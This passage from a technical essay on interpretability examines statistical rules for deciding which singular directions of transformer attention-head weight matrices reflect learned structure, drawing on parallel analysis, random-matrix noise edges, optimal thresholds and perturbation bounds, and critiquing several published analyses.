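Very strong factors cause more trouble, because even a tenth of one can be larger than the noise, which raises the threshold for every other factor. Dobriban calls this shadowing. In a simulation with two factors, both well above the noise, parallel analysis found both until the stronger was about four times as strong as the weaker. Once the ratio reached about six, it consistently missed the weaker one. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips (2020)* reports a similar limit, a ratio of about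 four, for a variant that randomly flips the signs of the entries instead of moving them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals (2026)* still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation. They subtract each accepted component from the data and recompute the threshold from what is left. They also replace the shuffles with a formula for the noise edge, based on the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the same threshold every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster in their tests. In simulations, deflation recovered the hidden factors. On real data it could fail completely. They applied four versions of the method to genetic data from 1,043 people at 9,730 positions on one chromosome:

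| Version | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffling | 212 |
| Formula for the noise edge | 122 |
| The same formula, with deflation | 1,042 |
| Deflation, keeping only factors that can be estimated accurately | 4 |

The first two thresholds were close together, but so many singular values lay near them that the counts differed by 90. With deflation, removing each factor lowered the threshold enough to admit the next, until nothing was left. Dobriban and Owen prefer the last version but consider it conservative, because they could see clear structure in at least the first eight components.

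### From students and tests to weights

Psychologists use retention rules to judge whether a factor would appear again in a new sample of students. A weight matrix has no sampling error, because its rows were not drawn from a larger population. The nearest equivalent for a head would be to retrain the model from new random seeds, with the number of training runs as the sample size. A researcher who compares a single trained head with a null model finds out only whether a head that had learned nothing could plausibly have a direction this strong.

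Kaiser's cutoff of one has no clear meaning for weights, because they have no unit of variance. Doubling $W_Q$ doubles every singular value of the QK matrix, which could change how many exceed the cutoff without changing any direction. Since the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix average one, an analogous rule could keep the directions whose squared singular value is above the average for the head's $d_h$ directions. But like Kaiser's original rule, it would keep directions that are only noise. In a product of two Gaussian matrices with GPT-2 small's dimensions, about 28 of the 64 directions are above average.

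The scree test and the fixed share of variance need only a list of numbers, so they can be applied to any spectrum. But most of the rationale for the scree test doesn't carry over to a trained head. Factor analysts treat the gentle slope after the elbow as sampling error, whereas that part of a head's spectrum may reflect something the head has learned. The rationale for the fixed share carries over almost entirely, because that rule only measures how much of the original matrix the retained components reconstruct.

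Bartlett's test and Velicer's rule are harder to adapt because both need a set of variables and a set of observations. For the QK matrix, only the coordinates of the residual stream could fill these roles, and in GPT-2 small the rank cap makes most of the eigenvalues zero, which makes Bartlett's statistic infinite. One could try $W_Q$ instead, treating its 64 rows as variables and its 768 columns as observations. But one can always choose the invertible matrix A from the previous section so that the rows of $W_Q$ become perpendicular and equal in length, changing $W_K$ to compensate. Then all the eigenvalues are equal and every correlation (measured as the cosine between two rows) is zero, so Bartlett's test doesn't reject its null hypothesis and Velicer's rule keeps no components, even though the head computes exactly what it did before.

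Parallel analysis is the one rule whose logic can be rebuilt for a head:

1. Decompose the QK matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and split the singular values evenly between the two sides, so that $W_Q = \Sigma^{1/2}U^\top$ and $W_K = \Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$, leaving out the directions with zero strength.
2. Apply the same random rotation to both. This leaves their product unchanged and makes the rows interchangeable.
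3. Shuffle the entries of each matrix separately, or redraw them from a Gaussian distribution with the same average squared entry.
4. Multiply the two new matrices and record the singular values of the product.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then compare the real singular values with the random ones in order, stopping at the first that fails.

The even split solves the scale problem from the previous section. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have energies $E_Q$ and $E_K$, the redrawn product has an expected energy of $E_Q E_K/d_h$, which depends on A. The even split gives the smallest value that any choice of A can give:

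$$\frac{(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_{d_h})^2}{d_h}.$$

The null's root-mean-square singular value then equals the real head's average singular value, which doesn't depend on A. At GPT-2 small's dimensions, the largest singular value of the redrawn product is about 1.4 times that average. Using it as the cutoff is slightly too lenient, because the even split sets the null about 2% too low even for an untrained head. Dobriban and Owen suggest requiring a factor to exceed the noise edge by 5% to be worth interpreting, and the same margin would cover this error. This raises the cutoff for a GPT-2 head to about 1.5 times its average singular value.

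The entries can be shuffled within each column or across the whole matrix. Psychologists shuffle within columns, where each column holds the scores on one test, because scores can be swapped between students but not between tests. Shuffling $W_Q$ within columns keeps the total weight on each residual coordinate, so only the way a head combines coordinates can count as learned. A coordinate with very large weights stays large in the shuffled matrices, which raises the threshold for every other direction. Shuffling the whole matrix spreads those weights across coordinates, so a head's preference for particular coordinates can count as learned too.

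Dobriban's proof doesn't apply to the rebuilt method, because it covers a signal added to a single noise matrix, not to a product of two. The 92–98% accuracy in the table above doesn't apply either, because it comes from simulations of survey-like data. Nobody knows the true number of directions in a trained head, so the method's accuracy can't be checked there, but a researcher could add a known number of directions to random $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matrices and see how many the method recovers.

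Shadowing also occurs with attention heads. Suppose a head has one singular value of 40, one of 2, and 62 equal to 1. The average is 1.6, so the cutoff is about 2.4 and the second direction fails. If the first singular value were 1 instead of 40, the cutoff would be about 1.5 and the second direction would pass, although it had not changed. Deflation fixes this case. Subtracting the first direction and redrawing the rest lowers the cutoff to about 1.5, so the second direction passes and the remaining 62 fail.

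Deflation can also keep too many components, as it did on the genetic data. Suppose a head has 64 singular values, each 5% smaller than the one before, with no gap anywhere. A single cutoff at 1.5 times the average keeps 16 directions. Deflation keeps more than 50, because removing each direction lowers the average of the rest.

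## Where does random-matrix theory put the edge of the noise?

Random-matrix theory gives a formula for the noise edge, which parallel analysis estimates by simulation. The edge is the value that the top singular value of a random matrix approaches as the matrix grows. Researchers who apply the theory to transformers usually treat singular values above the edge (the outliers) as learned and the rest (the bulk) as noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the outliers as "structured, task-relevant directions" and the bulk as noise-like. This interpretation holds only if the formula is right for the matrix and the bulk of a trained matrix is noise.

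### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Take a random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and write c for m/n. Its entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. Divide the squared singular values by their average. As the matrix grows with c fixed, their histogram approaches the Marchenko–Pastur curve

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x_+ - x)(x - x_-)}}{2\pi c\,x}, \qquad x_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt{c})^2,$$

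with nothing outside the interval from $x_-$ to $x_+$.

The query matrix of one GPT-2 small head is 64 by 768, so c is 1/12, and the squared singular values of pure noise of that shape run from 0.51 to 1.66 times their mean. The largest singular value is therefore about 1.29 times the root-mean-square one. The values spread out because 64 random vectors in 768 dimensions are only roughly perpendicular. The range of squared values is narrower for a 128-by-4,096 matrix, at 0.68 to 1.38, and widest for a square matrix, at 0 to 4.

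The entries have to be independent but not necessarily Gaussian, and the largest singular value converges to the edge only if very large entries are rare enough (the fourth moment must be finite). A typical weight matrix meets these conditions at initialisation, before training has introduced any correlations (*SETOL*, 2025).

### Fluctuations, and a thousand heads

In a matrix of finite size, the largest squared singular value lands slightly above or below the edge. The size of these fluctuations follows the Tracy–Widom distribution. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use it to raise the cutoff to

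$$x_+ + t\; n^{-2/3}\, c^{-1/6}\,(1+\sqrt c)^{4/3},$$

where t is a percentile of the distribution. *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (2012) puts the 50th percentile at −1.27, the 95th at 0.98 and the 99th at 2.02. For a GPT-2 query matrix the factor multiplying t is only 0.025, so even the 99th percentile raises the cutoff from 1.66 to 1.71.

The adjustment matters more when a researcher tests many heads. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024. Suppose 1,000 heads have learned nothing, and a researcher checks whether each one's largest singular value exceeds a cutoff. A random matrix exceeds the bare edge (t = 0) about 17% of the time, so using that edge as the cutoff would flag about 170 heads. A cutoff at the 95th percentile would flag about 50, and one at the 99th would flag about 10.

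A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Limiting the chance of any false alarm among a thousand heads to 5% means giving each head an error rate of 0.005%, which corresponds to a t of roughly 4.6. The cutoff on the singular value then rises from 1.29 to 1.33 times the root mean square, an increase of only 3%. The correction works even though heads in the same model are not independent, because it only adds up the individual error rates, but it does require the null model to be right.

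### When a learned direction becomes visible

Now suppose the matrix is noise plus one genuine direction of strength θ, measured in units of the noise's root-mean-square singular value. The direction pushes up the top singular value only if θ exceeds a sharp threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found this transition for the covariance of complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved a version for the singular values of rectangular matrices in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*.

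For independent noise, the critical strength is $c^{1/4}$. A weaker direction leaves the largest singular value at the edge, and the matrix's top singular vectors are close to perpendicular to the true ones. A stronger direction produces an outlier at

$$y = \sqrt{\left(\theta + \frac1\theta\right)\left(\theta + \frac c\theta\right)} .$$

The outlier's singular vectors are still tilted away from the true ones. In large matrices, the squared cosines of the two angles are

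$$\cos^2_{\text{short}} = \frac{\theta^4 - c}{\theta^4 + c\,\theta^2}, \qquad \cos^2_{\text{long}} = \frac{\theta^4 - c}{\theta^4 + \theta^2},$$

where "short" refers to the side with m coordinates and "long" to the side with n. In a square matrix these reduce to an outlier at θ + 1/θ and a squared cosine of 1 − 1/θ² on both sides. Directions of strength 1.7 and 2.5 therefore appear as singular values of about 2.3 and 2.9, with squared cosines of 0.65 and 0.84.

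The formulas are accurate even for fairly small matrices. Nishikawa and colleagues planted directions of strength 3 and 2 in 100-by-200 noise matrices. The average squared cosines were 0.940 and 0.859, close to the theoretical values of 0.939 and 0.860.

For a GPT-2 query matrix, the long side is the residual stream, which is the side researchers interpret. The critical strength for this matrix is 0.54. A planted direction of strength 1 produces an outlier at 1.47, well above the edge at 1.29. The squared cosine between the outlier's singular vector and the planted direction is 0.85 on the short side but only 0.46 on the long side, so the residual-stream vector is about 47 degrees off. This is still far closer than chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If a researcher converts the vector into tokens, the strongest ones may well be right,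 but more than half of the vector's squared length is noise. A head with no outliers may also have learned something too weak to produce one.

### Why the best cutoff lies above the edge

Keeping a direction just above the edge can make the estimate worse, even if the direction is real. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) looked for the cutoff that best recovers a low-rank matrix from independent noise, measuring error as the sum of squared differences between the entries of the true and estimated matrices.

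Their argument is short for a square matrix. If one discards a direction of strength θ, the error is its energy, θ². If one keeps it, the error is

$$y^2 + \theta^2 - 2\theta y\cos^2 = 2 + \frac{3}{\theta^2},$$

because the estimate includes an inflated singular value and tilted vectors. Just above the critical strength of 1, keeping the direction costs about 5 and discarding it costs about 1. The costs are equal when θ² = 3. Such a direction appears as a singular value of

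$$\sqrt3 + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} = \frac{4}{\sqrt3} \approx 2.309,$$

about 15% above the edge at 2. Gavish and Donoho proved that no other fixed cutoff has a lower error for any low-rank signal, in the limit of large matrices.

If the noise level is unknown, it can be estimated from the median singular value, since a few strong directions barely change the median. In a square random matrix, the median is about 0.808 times the root mean square, so the cutoff is 2.309/0.808 = 2.858 times the median.

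Both numbers change with the matrix's shape. For a GPT-2 query matrix, the optimal cutoff is 1.56 times the noise's root-mean-square singular value, or about 1.58 times the median. At that cutoff, a direction's residual-stream vector is still about 43 degrees from the true one. The rule is optimal for reconstructing a matrix, not for naming what a head does, so a researcher who wants to interpret individual vectors could reasonably choose a stricter cutoff, such as one that guarantees a squared cosine of 0.8.

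Converting the median to a noise level is easy to get wrong. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance, $\hat\sigma^2$, as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter one. For a square matrix, combining this estimate with the standard formula for the edge, $\hat\sigma^2(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, puts the cutoff at twice the median squared singular value. The true Marchenko–Pastur edge is 6.1 times that median. With the cutoff at twice the median, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers.

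That 31% is close to the 34% and 37% that Dewage and colleagues found for the value and key matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, which are square. For the 1,024-by-4,096 matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the same calculation gives a baseline of about 13%. So most of the outliers in LLaMA-2-7B could be noise, and the fall in proportions between the two models may largely reflect the shape of the matrices. Dewage and colleagues call their threshold approximate because trained weights aren't Gaussian, but it would still count noise as outliers if they were.

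### The edge for a QK matrix

A QK matrix is a product of two matrices, so it needs its own edge. One can calculate it from a result in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices* (Burda, Jarosz and colleagues, 2010). *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* (Swain, Ridout and Nemenman, 2025) solves the same problem for two unrelated data sets, where the number of samples corresponds to the head dimension and the number of variables to the width of the residual stream.

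Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have independent Gaussian entries, and let $c = d_h/d$. The nonzero squared singular values of $W_Q^\top W_K$ are the eigenvalues of the small matrix $(W_Q W_Q^\top)(W_K W_K^\top)$. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Free probability, a branch of mathematics that deals with large random matrices, assigns each matrix a function called its S-transform. For $W_Q W_Q^\top$, scaled so that its eigenvalues average one, this is $1/(1+cz)$. The other factor has the same one.
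2. When two large random matrices are independent, the S-transform of their product is the product of their S-transforms, here $1/(1+cz)^2$.
3. For a point x outside the bulk, let z be the average of $\lambda/(x-\lambda)$ over the squared singular values λ. The S-transform links the two by
$$x = \frac{1+z}{z\,S(z)} = \frac{(1+z)(1+cz)^2}{z}.$$
4. The edges are the points where this curve turns, so that dx/dz = 0. Differentiating the logarithm gives
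$$\frac{1}{1+z} + \frac{2c}{1+cz} - \frac1z = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad 2cz^2 + cz - 1 = 0 .$$

For GPT-2 small, c = 1/12 and the last equation becomes 2z² + z − 12 = 0. Its solutions, 2.21 and −2.71, put the edges at 2.04 and 0.38. For any c, the edges are

$$x_\pm = \frac{8 + 20c - c^2 \pm \sqrt{c}\,(8+c)^{3/2}}{8},$$

which agrees with the formula of Swain and colleagues after rescaling. The same four steps with a single factor return the Marchenko–Pastur edges. Setting c = 1 gives 27/4, the value that Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Statistical Mechanics of Random Matrices*, gives for a product of two square matrices.

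| Shape of each factor | One random matrix | Product of two |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 768 (GPT-2 small) | 0.51 to 1.66 | 0.38 to 2.04 |
| 128 by 4,096 (LLaMA-3-8B) | 0.68 to 1.38 | 0.58 to 1.58 |
| Square | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6.75 |

These ranges are for squared singular values with an average of one. They explain why the simulations in *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* exceeded the single-matrix limit. About 8% of the product's squared singular values lie between the single-matrix edge of 1.66 and the product's edge of 2.04. Anyone who applied the single-matrix edge to GPT-2's QK matrices would therefore count about five directions as learned in every untrained head. The choice of formula matters far more here than the correction for multiple testing.

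The edge for the product's singular values is 1.43 times their root mean square, or about 1.48 times their median. The fluctuations are also larger than for a single matrix. Under the same Tracy–Widom scaling, a cutoff of about 1.50 times the root mean square gives a 5% chance of any false alarm in a thousand heads, which is close to the cutoff from the rebuilt parallel analysis.

The critical strength changes too, because it depends on the distribution of the noise's singular values, as Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi showed. For a direction added to a random QK matrix of GPT-2's size, their formula gives a critical strength of about 1.2 times the noise's root-mean-square singular value. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation adds the learned direction directly to the QK matrix. Training instead changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which also creates cross terms between what each matrix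 has learned and the noise in the other. I know of no version of the Gavish–Donoho cutoff for this case.

### Trained weights are not signal plus noise

All of these results apply to matrices made of a few learned directions plus independent noise. Nishikawa and colleagues adopt this model for trained networks because training starts from random weights and the learned part emerges gradually. But each training step depends on the current weights, so what a network learns depends on its starting weights. Weight decay also shrinks the initial random part, and little of it may be left after long training. A bulk that fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve doesn't prove that the bulk is independent noise, because many structured matrices have the same singular values as a random one. For example, multiplying a random matrix by any fixed rotation leaves its singular values unchanged.

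The noise level is also harder to estimate when the curve fits poorly. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the curve to small image classifiers. In the first layer of one network, the two methods kept 51 and 47 of 1,024 directions after training on handwritten digits. After training on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, they kept 226 and 260, and the spectrum matched the curve less well. Attention layers may be harder than most. *Decoding Transformers Spectra* reports that they follow the curve less closely than feed-forward layers do and deviate noticeably at the edge.

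Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney make a more radical objection. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises, training creates strong correlations throughout a weight matrix. The spectrum of a well-trained layer then often has a power-law tail, where the density of squared singular values falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$. Such a tail has no edge, so the number of directions depends on where the researcher chooses to cut. If α is 4, raising the cutoff on squared singular values by 20% removes 42% of the values above it, wherever the cutoff started.

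*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) measured α in language models with the theory's software, WeightWatcher, and treated values above 6 as random-like. In a standard model with 64 million parameters, 78% of layers fell below 6 after training on a million tokens, and 88% after 118 million. But a low fitted α doesn't prove that a layer's spectrum is heavy-tailed, because the software can fit a power law to a spectrum that some other curve describes better. Nishikawa and colleagues tested the heavy-tailed hypothesis on the fully connected layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, and rejected it, citing earlier tests that rejected it for two smaller networks. Larger models may behave differently.

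A single head has too few singular values to settle the question. If a researcher fits a power law to the 20 largest of a head's 64 squared singular values and gets an α of 4, the standard error is about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.7$, so any α from about 2.7 to 5.3 would be plausible.

A few huge weights can also produce outliers. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) treats each such weight as a planted direction, which escapes the bulk once it is strong enough. The critical strength implies that a single weight in an m-by-n matrix creates an outlier if it exceeds $(mn)^{1/4}$ standard deviations. This threshold is about 15 standard deviations for a GPT-2 query matrix and 64 for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Researchers can check whether a single weight caused an outlier by looking at the outlier's singular vectors. Prakash and Martin note that the singular vectors of a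 random matrix are spread over all coordinates, whereas those of an outlier caused by one weight concentrate on that weight's row and column.

If a QK matrix has a singular value well above its product edge, the matrix is very unlikely to be a product of two random matrices. It doesn't follow that the values below the edge are noise, which is the usual conclusion and has to be tested with ablations.

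### A test case: latent attention

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, used these tools to compare standard attention with multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing queries and keys into shorter vectors. They trained three 12-layer models with about 130 million parameters each on 2.2 billion tokens. One used standard attention, and the other two used latent attention with different ways of encoding position. "Pre-RoPE" applies the rotations before expanding the compressed vectors, while in "decoupled" all heads share one set of rotated coordinates.

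For each layer they computed the matrix $W_Q W_K^\top / d_{\text{in}}$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stack the weights of all the heads and $d_{\text{in}}$ is the width of their input. They compared its squared singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur edge $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, where γ is the number of rows in each stack divided by $d_{\text{in}}$. Among other things, they measured the distance from the edge to the largest value, the number of outliers and the outliers' share of the energy. Perplexity, in the last row below, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

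| | Standard | Pre-RoPE | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value minus edge | about 2 | smaller | near 0 |
| Outliers per layer | 60–65 | 60–65 | 0 |
| Energy in outliers | nearly 70% | nearly 70% | below 30% |
| Perplexity | 26.89 | 27.72 | 26.86 |

Jha and Reagen conclude that standard attention concentrates its capacity in a few dominant directions, and that sharing the rotated coordinates prevents this. But their null model does not fit the matrix, which is a product of two factors. In the standard model both factors are 768 by 768, so γ is 1 and they place the edge at 4. The edge for a product of two such random matrices is 6.75. With random weights of variance one, the scale their edge assumes, about 47 of the 768 squared singular values (6%) would exceed 4, not far below the 60 to 65 they counted. Those 47 values would hold about 31% of the energy. The reported 70% is well above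 that, so the standard model probably does have some learned structure, but the number of outliers is poor evidence for it.

The figures for latent attention have a more basic problem. Jha and Reagen give the input width there as 32, so $W_Q W_K^\top$ has at most 32 nonzero singular values and cannot have 60 outliers. The decoupled model reportedly has no outliers but up to 30% of its energy in them, which is also impossible if both figures use the same edge. The scale is also wrong. With random weights of variance one, the 32 nonzero squared singular values in the decoupled model would average 144, while the formula puts the edge at about 20, so pure noise would give 32 outliers. A count of zero probably means that the actual weights are small, and it can't show that they lack structure.

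Even with the right edge, the results would reveal little about what the heads do. Attention scores depend on each head's own QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, whereas $W_Q W_K^\top$ compares every query row with every key row, including rows from different heads. If a head's queries depend on one set of features in the current token and its keys depend on a completely different set in earlier tokens, its query rows could be perpendicular to all its key rows. Its block of $W_Q W_K^\top$ would then be zero even if the head attended strongly.

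The perplexities don't support the idea that outliers waste capacity either. The standard and decoupled models predict text equally well, although one reportedly has more than twice as much of its energy in outliers. Another version of latent attention, which doesn't encode position, had about 80% of its energy in outliers and a much worse perplexity of 31.54. But removing information about word order would probably hurt a language model whatever it did to the spectrum.

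## What does a gap between singular values show?

A noise edge comes from comparing a head with a random matrix. Some researchers skip that comparison and look for a gap, a point in the head's own spectrum where one singular value is much larger than the next. A gap can inform two separate decisions: how many directions to keep, and whether each of those directions is definite enough to name. Rules for the first usually use the ratio between neighbouring singular values. The second depends on the difference between them, and the two can disagree. Singular values of 0.28 and 0.14 have a ratio of 2, but a change of size 0.07 to the matrix can make them equal. For 40 and 36 the ratio is only 1.1, but it takes a change of size 2. (The size of a change here means its largest singular value.)

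### Cutting at the largest ratio

The best-known ratio rule comes from economics. Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, list the eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ of the data's variance matrix and keep

$$\hat k = \arg\max_{1 \le k \le k_{\max}} \frac{\mu_k}{\mu_{k+1}}$$

factors. This formula replaces the judgement by eye in the scree test. It works because, as the number of variables grows, the eigenvalues that belong to common factors grow without limit while the others stay bounded. With three factors of similar strength, the ratio of the third eigenvalue to the fourth eventually exceeds all the others. The limit $k_{\max}$ keeps the search away from the end of the list, where two tiny eigenvalues can have a large ratio by accident.

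Nothing in a trained head corresponds to that growth. A head has a fixed number of directions, and no theory predicts an ever-growing gap between the learned ones and the rest. The rule also returns a number even when there is no structure to find. In a random QK matrix of GPT-2's size, neighbouring singular values differ by a little over 1% on average, rising to about 2% at the top of the spectrum and 3% at the bottom. So without an upper limit, the rule would often keep either one direction or 63 in an untrained head. If each singular value is exactly 5% smaller than the one before, all the ratios are equal and the answer depends on rounding errors.

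Factors of unequal strength cause a different error. *Identifying the number of factors from singular values* (2014) points out that if factors come in three levels of strength, the ratio rule finds the strongest group and omits the others. The head from the discussion of shadowing has singular values of 40, 2 and then 1 repeated 62 times. The first two ratios are 20 and 2, so the rule keeps only the first direction, although the second is twice as strong as each one below it.

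Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied the rule to training updates instead of weights. Xu saved a model every 200 steps and flattened the change between consecutive saves into a vector. Xu then stacked ten of these vectors and cut their ten singular values at the largest ratio. The paper reports two directions for a model with 51 million parameters and three for a GPT-2 with 124 million, and describes the cut as the boundary between learning and noise.

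Xu chose the GPT-2 figure without using the rule, by ranking the ratios according to how closely each one tracked the model's loss on held-out text. The ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ ranked first with a correlation of 0.87, just ahead of $\sigma_4/\sigma_5$ at 0.86, even though $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ averaged only about 1.08. The largest ratio gave one or two directions, depending on the stage of training, and the Marchenko–Pastur edge gave seven. In a companion paper, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), Xu calculates that all ten singular values lie well above the threshold for detecting a signal in noise. By that calculation, the directions below the cut are weaker signal rather than noise.

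The companion paper also reports that, without an upper limit, the rule kept eight or nine directions out of ten in some smaller models because of ratios such as 0.28 to 0.14 between the last two singular values. To correct this, Xu multiplies each ratio by that singular value's share of the total, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) applies a similar weighting to updates of attention weights. The weighted rule kept one direction in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the plain rule. But the weighted rule is biased towards small counts by construction, because these shares shrink down the list.

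### How far a direction can turn

The second use of a gap rests on theorems about what happens to singular vectors when a matrix changes slightly. For a head, the change might come from a few more training steps, or from rounding the weights to save memory. Davis and Kahan proved the result for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Wedin extended it to singular vectors in 1972. If M becomes M + E, the subspace of the top k directions turns by an angle θ that satisfies

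$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert E\rVert}{\sigma_k - \tilde\sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\tilde\sigma_{k+1}$ is a singular value of the changed matrix and $\lVert E\rVert$ is the size of the change. *An exact sinΘ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) gives the bound in this form. Roughly, the rotation is at most the change divided by the gap.

The denominator mixes old and new singular values, which is awkward for anyone who has only one of the two matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed the mixture at the cost of a factor of two. For the j-th eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, their bound is

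$$\sin\theta_j \;\le\; \frac{2\lVert E\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\; \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})} .$$

To bound how far a single singular vector can move when the matrix changes, there must be a gap between its singular value and those on either side. The version of Wedin's theorem in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a bound for singular vectors, but it applies only if the change to the matrix is smaller than the gap.

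A two-dimensional case shows how badly things can go when the gap is small. Suppose a head's QK matrix acts on two features, with the first coordinate standing for names and the second for places:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top direction is purely names. Now let the weights shift a little:

$$M + \begin{pmatrix} -0.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

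The singular values are still 1.01 and 0.99, but the top direction is now an equal mixture of names and places, 45 degrees from where it was. The change has size 0.014 and the gap is 0.02, so the bound on sin θ is 0.71, which equals the sine of 45 degrees. Subtracting 0.02 from the first entry of M and adding 0.02 to the last would instead swap the two directions. In both cases the head does almost the same thing as before, because no query–key product changes by more than 0.02 for inputs of length one. If the singular values had been 2 and 1, the first change would have turned the top direction by only 0.6 degrees.

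The same thing can happen gradually. Replace the diagonal entries of the last matrix with 1 + s and 1 − s, and let s fall from 0.1 to −0.1. The singular values come within 0.02 of each other, then move apart without crossing. As this happens, the top direction turns from nearly pure names to nearly pure places. Physicists call this an avoided crossing, and Xu uses it to describe how the leading directions of training updates swap order. A researcher who tracked a head's "first direction" across checkpoints could see the head's apparent function change completely while the weights changed smoothly.

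These are worst-case bounds, and random changes usually do less damage. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that for a low-rank matrix plus random noise, Wedin's bound can be loose or uninformative. Its sharper bound replaces the gap in one term with the singular value itself, which is usually much larger. The bound can be sharper because a random change to a 768-by-768 matrix spreads over so many pairs of directions that very little of it mixes any particular two. The change would have to be roughly fifty times the size of the gap between two neighbouring singular values to mix their directions strongly. Further training doesn't change weights at random, however, so this result is of limited use for comparing checkpoints.

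The left and right singular vectors of a matrix can also differ in stability. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) gives a separate bound for each side, whereas Wedin's theorem gives one bound for both. Separate bounds matter for $W_Q$ on its own because noise disturbs the long residual-stream side more than the short side. A QK matrix is square, so its shape makes neither side more stable.

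### Naming directions in a flat spectrum

If several singular values are exactly equal, the individual directions aren't merely unstable. They are not determined by the matrix in the first place. Suppose k singular values all equal s, and collect their singular vectors in the columns of U and V. This part of the matrix is $s\,UV^\top$, and for any k-by-k rotation R,

$$s\,(UR)(VR)^\top = s\,U R R^\top V^\top = s\,UV^\top .$$

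When singular values are equal, rotating their directions among themselves gives an equally valid decomposition. For the head with one singular value of 8 and 63 equal to 1, a top-five rule would keep one well-determined direction and four that depend on how the software breaks the tie.

In real heads the singular values are rarely exactly equal, so the software returns the same directions each time it decomposes the same weights, whether or not those directions are meaningful. A better check is to compare the directions from two late checkpoints, or to perturb the weights slightly and decompose them again. If the third direction becomes a mixture of the old third, fourth and fifth, it shouldn't be named separately.

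The subspace that those directions span may still be stable. If the names-and-places head had a third direction, with a singular value of 0.1, a change of size 0.014 could still turn the top direction by 45 degrees. But it would turn the plane of the top two by less than one degree, because the gap below that plane is 0.89. Yu and colleagues state the general result that a large gap around a group of directions keeps the old and new sets close only after a suitable rotation within the group. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that the original theorem concerns subspaces to avoid the problem of repeated eigenvalues.

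So a researcher can often describe a flat part of a spectrum as a whole. The rotation R acts on both sides at once, so the map from what the head reads to what it writes stays fixed even though the individual pairs of singular vectors change. For an OV matrix, it might be reasonable to say that the head copies whatever lies in a certain ten-dimensional subspace. To say that the fourth direction in that subspace copies colours, the researcher would need evidence from outside the spectrum, such as the directions along which real text varies.

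A direction with wide gaps on both sides might still not match a feature. The theorems guarantee only that a small change in the weights will barely change the direction.

### Gaps without learning

Some gaps are there before training starts, though people often take a large gap as a sign that training has produced structure. The clearest example concerns attention matrices rather than the weight matrices discussed so far. For a text of T tokens, a head's attention matrix A is the T-by-T table of its attention weights, and it changes with every text.

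Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this matrix in a head with random Gaussian query and key weights, reading tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length one. They proved that as T grows, the largest singular value approaches 1 while the second shrinks like $2\sigma/\sqrt T$, where σ depends only on the scale of the weights. The softmax is responsible. It makes every entry positive and every row sum to one, so

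$$A = \frac1T \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + A^\perp ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The first term averages all the tokens and has a singular value of exactly 1. The second contains the head's random preferences, which get weaker relative to the average as the text gets longer. Nait Saada and colleagues also found the gap in untrained RoBERTa and TinyBERT models reading real sentences, whose token vectors aren't perpendicular.

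Their proof treats the entries of A, before each row is rescaled to sum to one, as independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, show that they are not, because scores in the same row share a query and scores in the same column share a key. This is the same kind of dependence that makes the Marchenko–Pastur law wrong for a random QK matrix. In their corrected model, the bulk of $\sqrt T A$ has the same singular values, for large matrices, as

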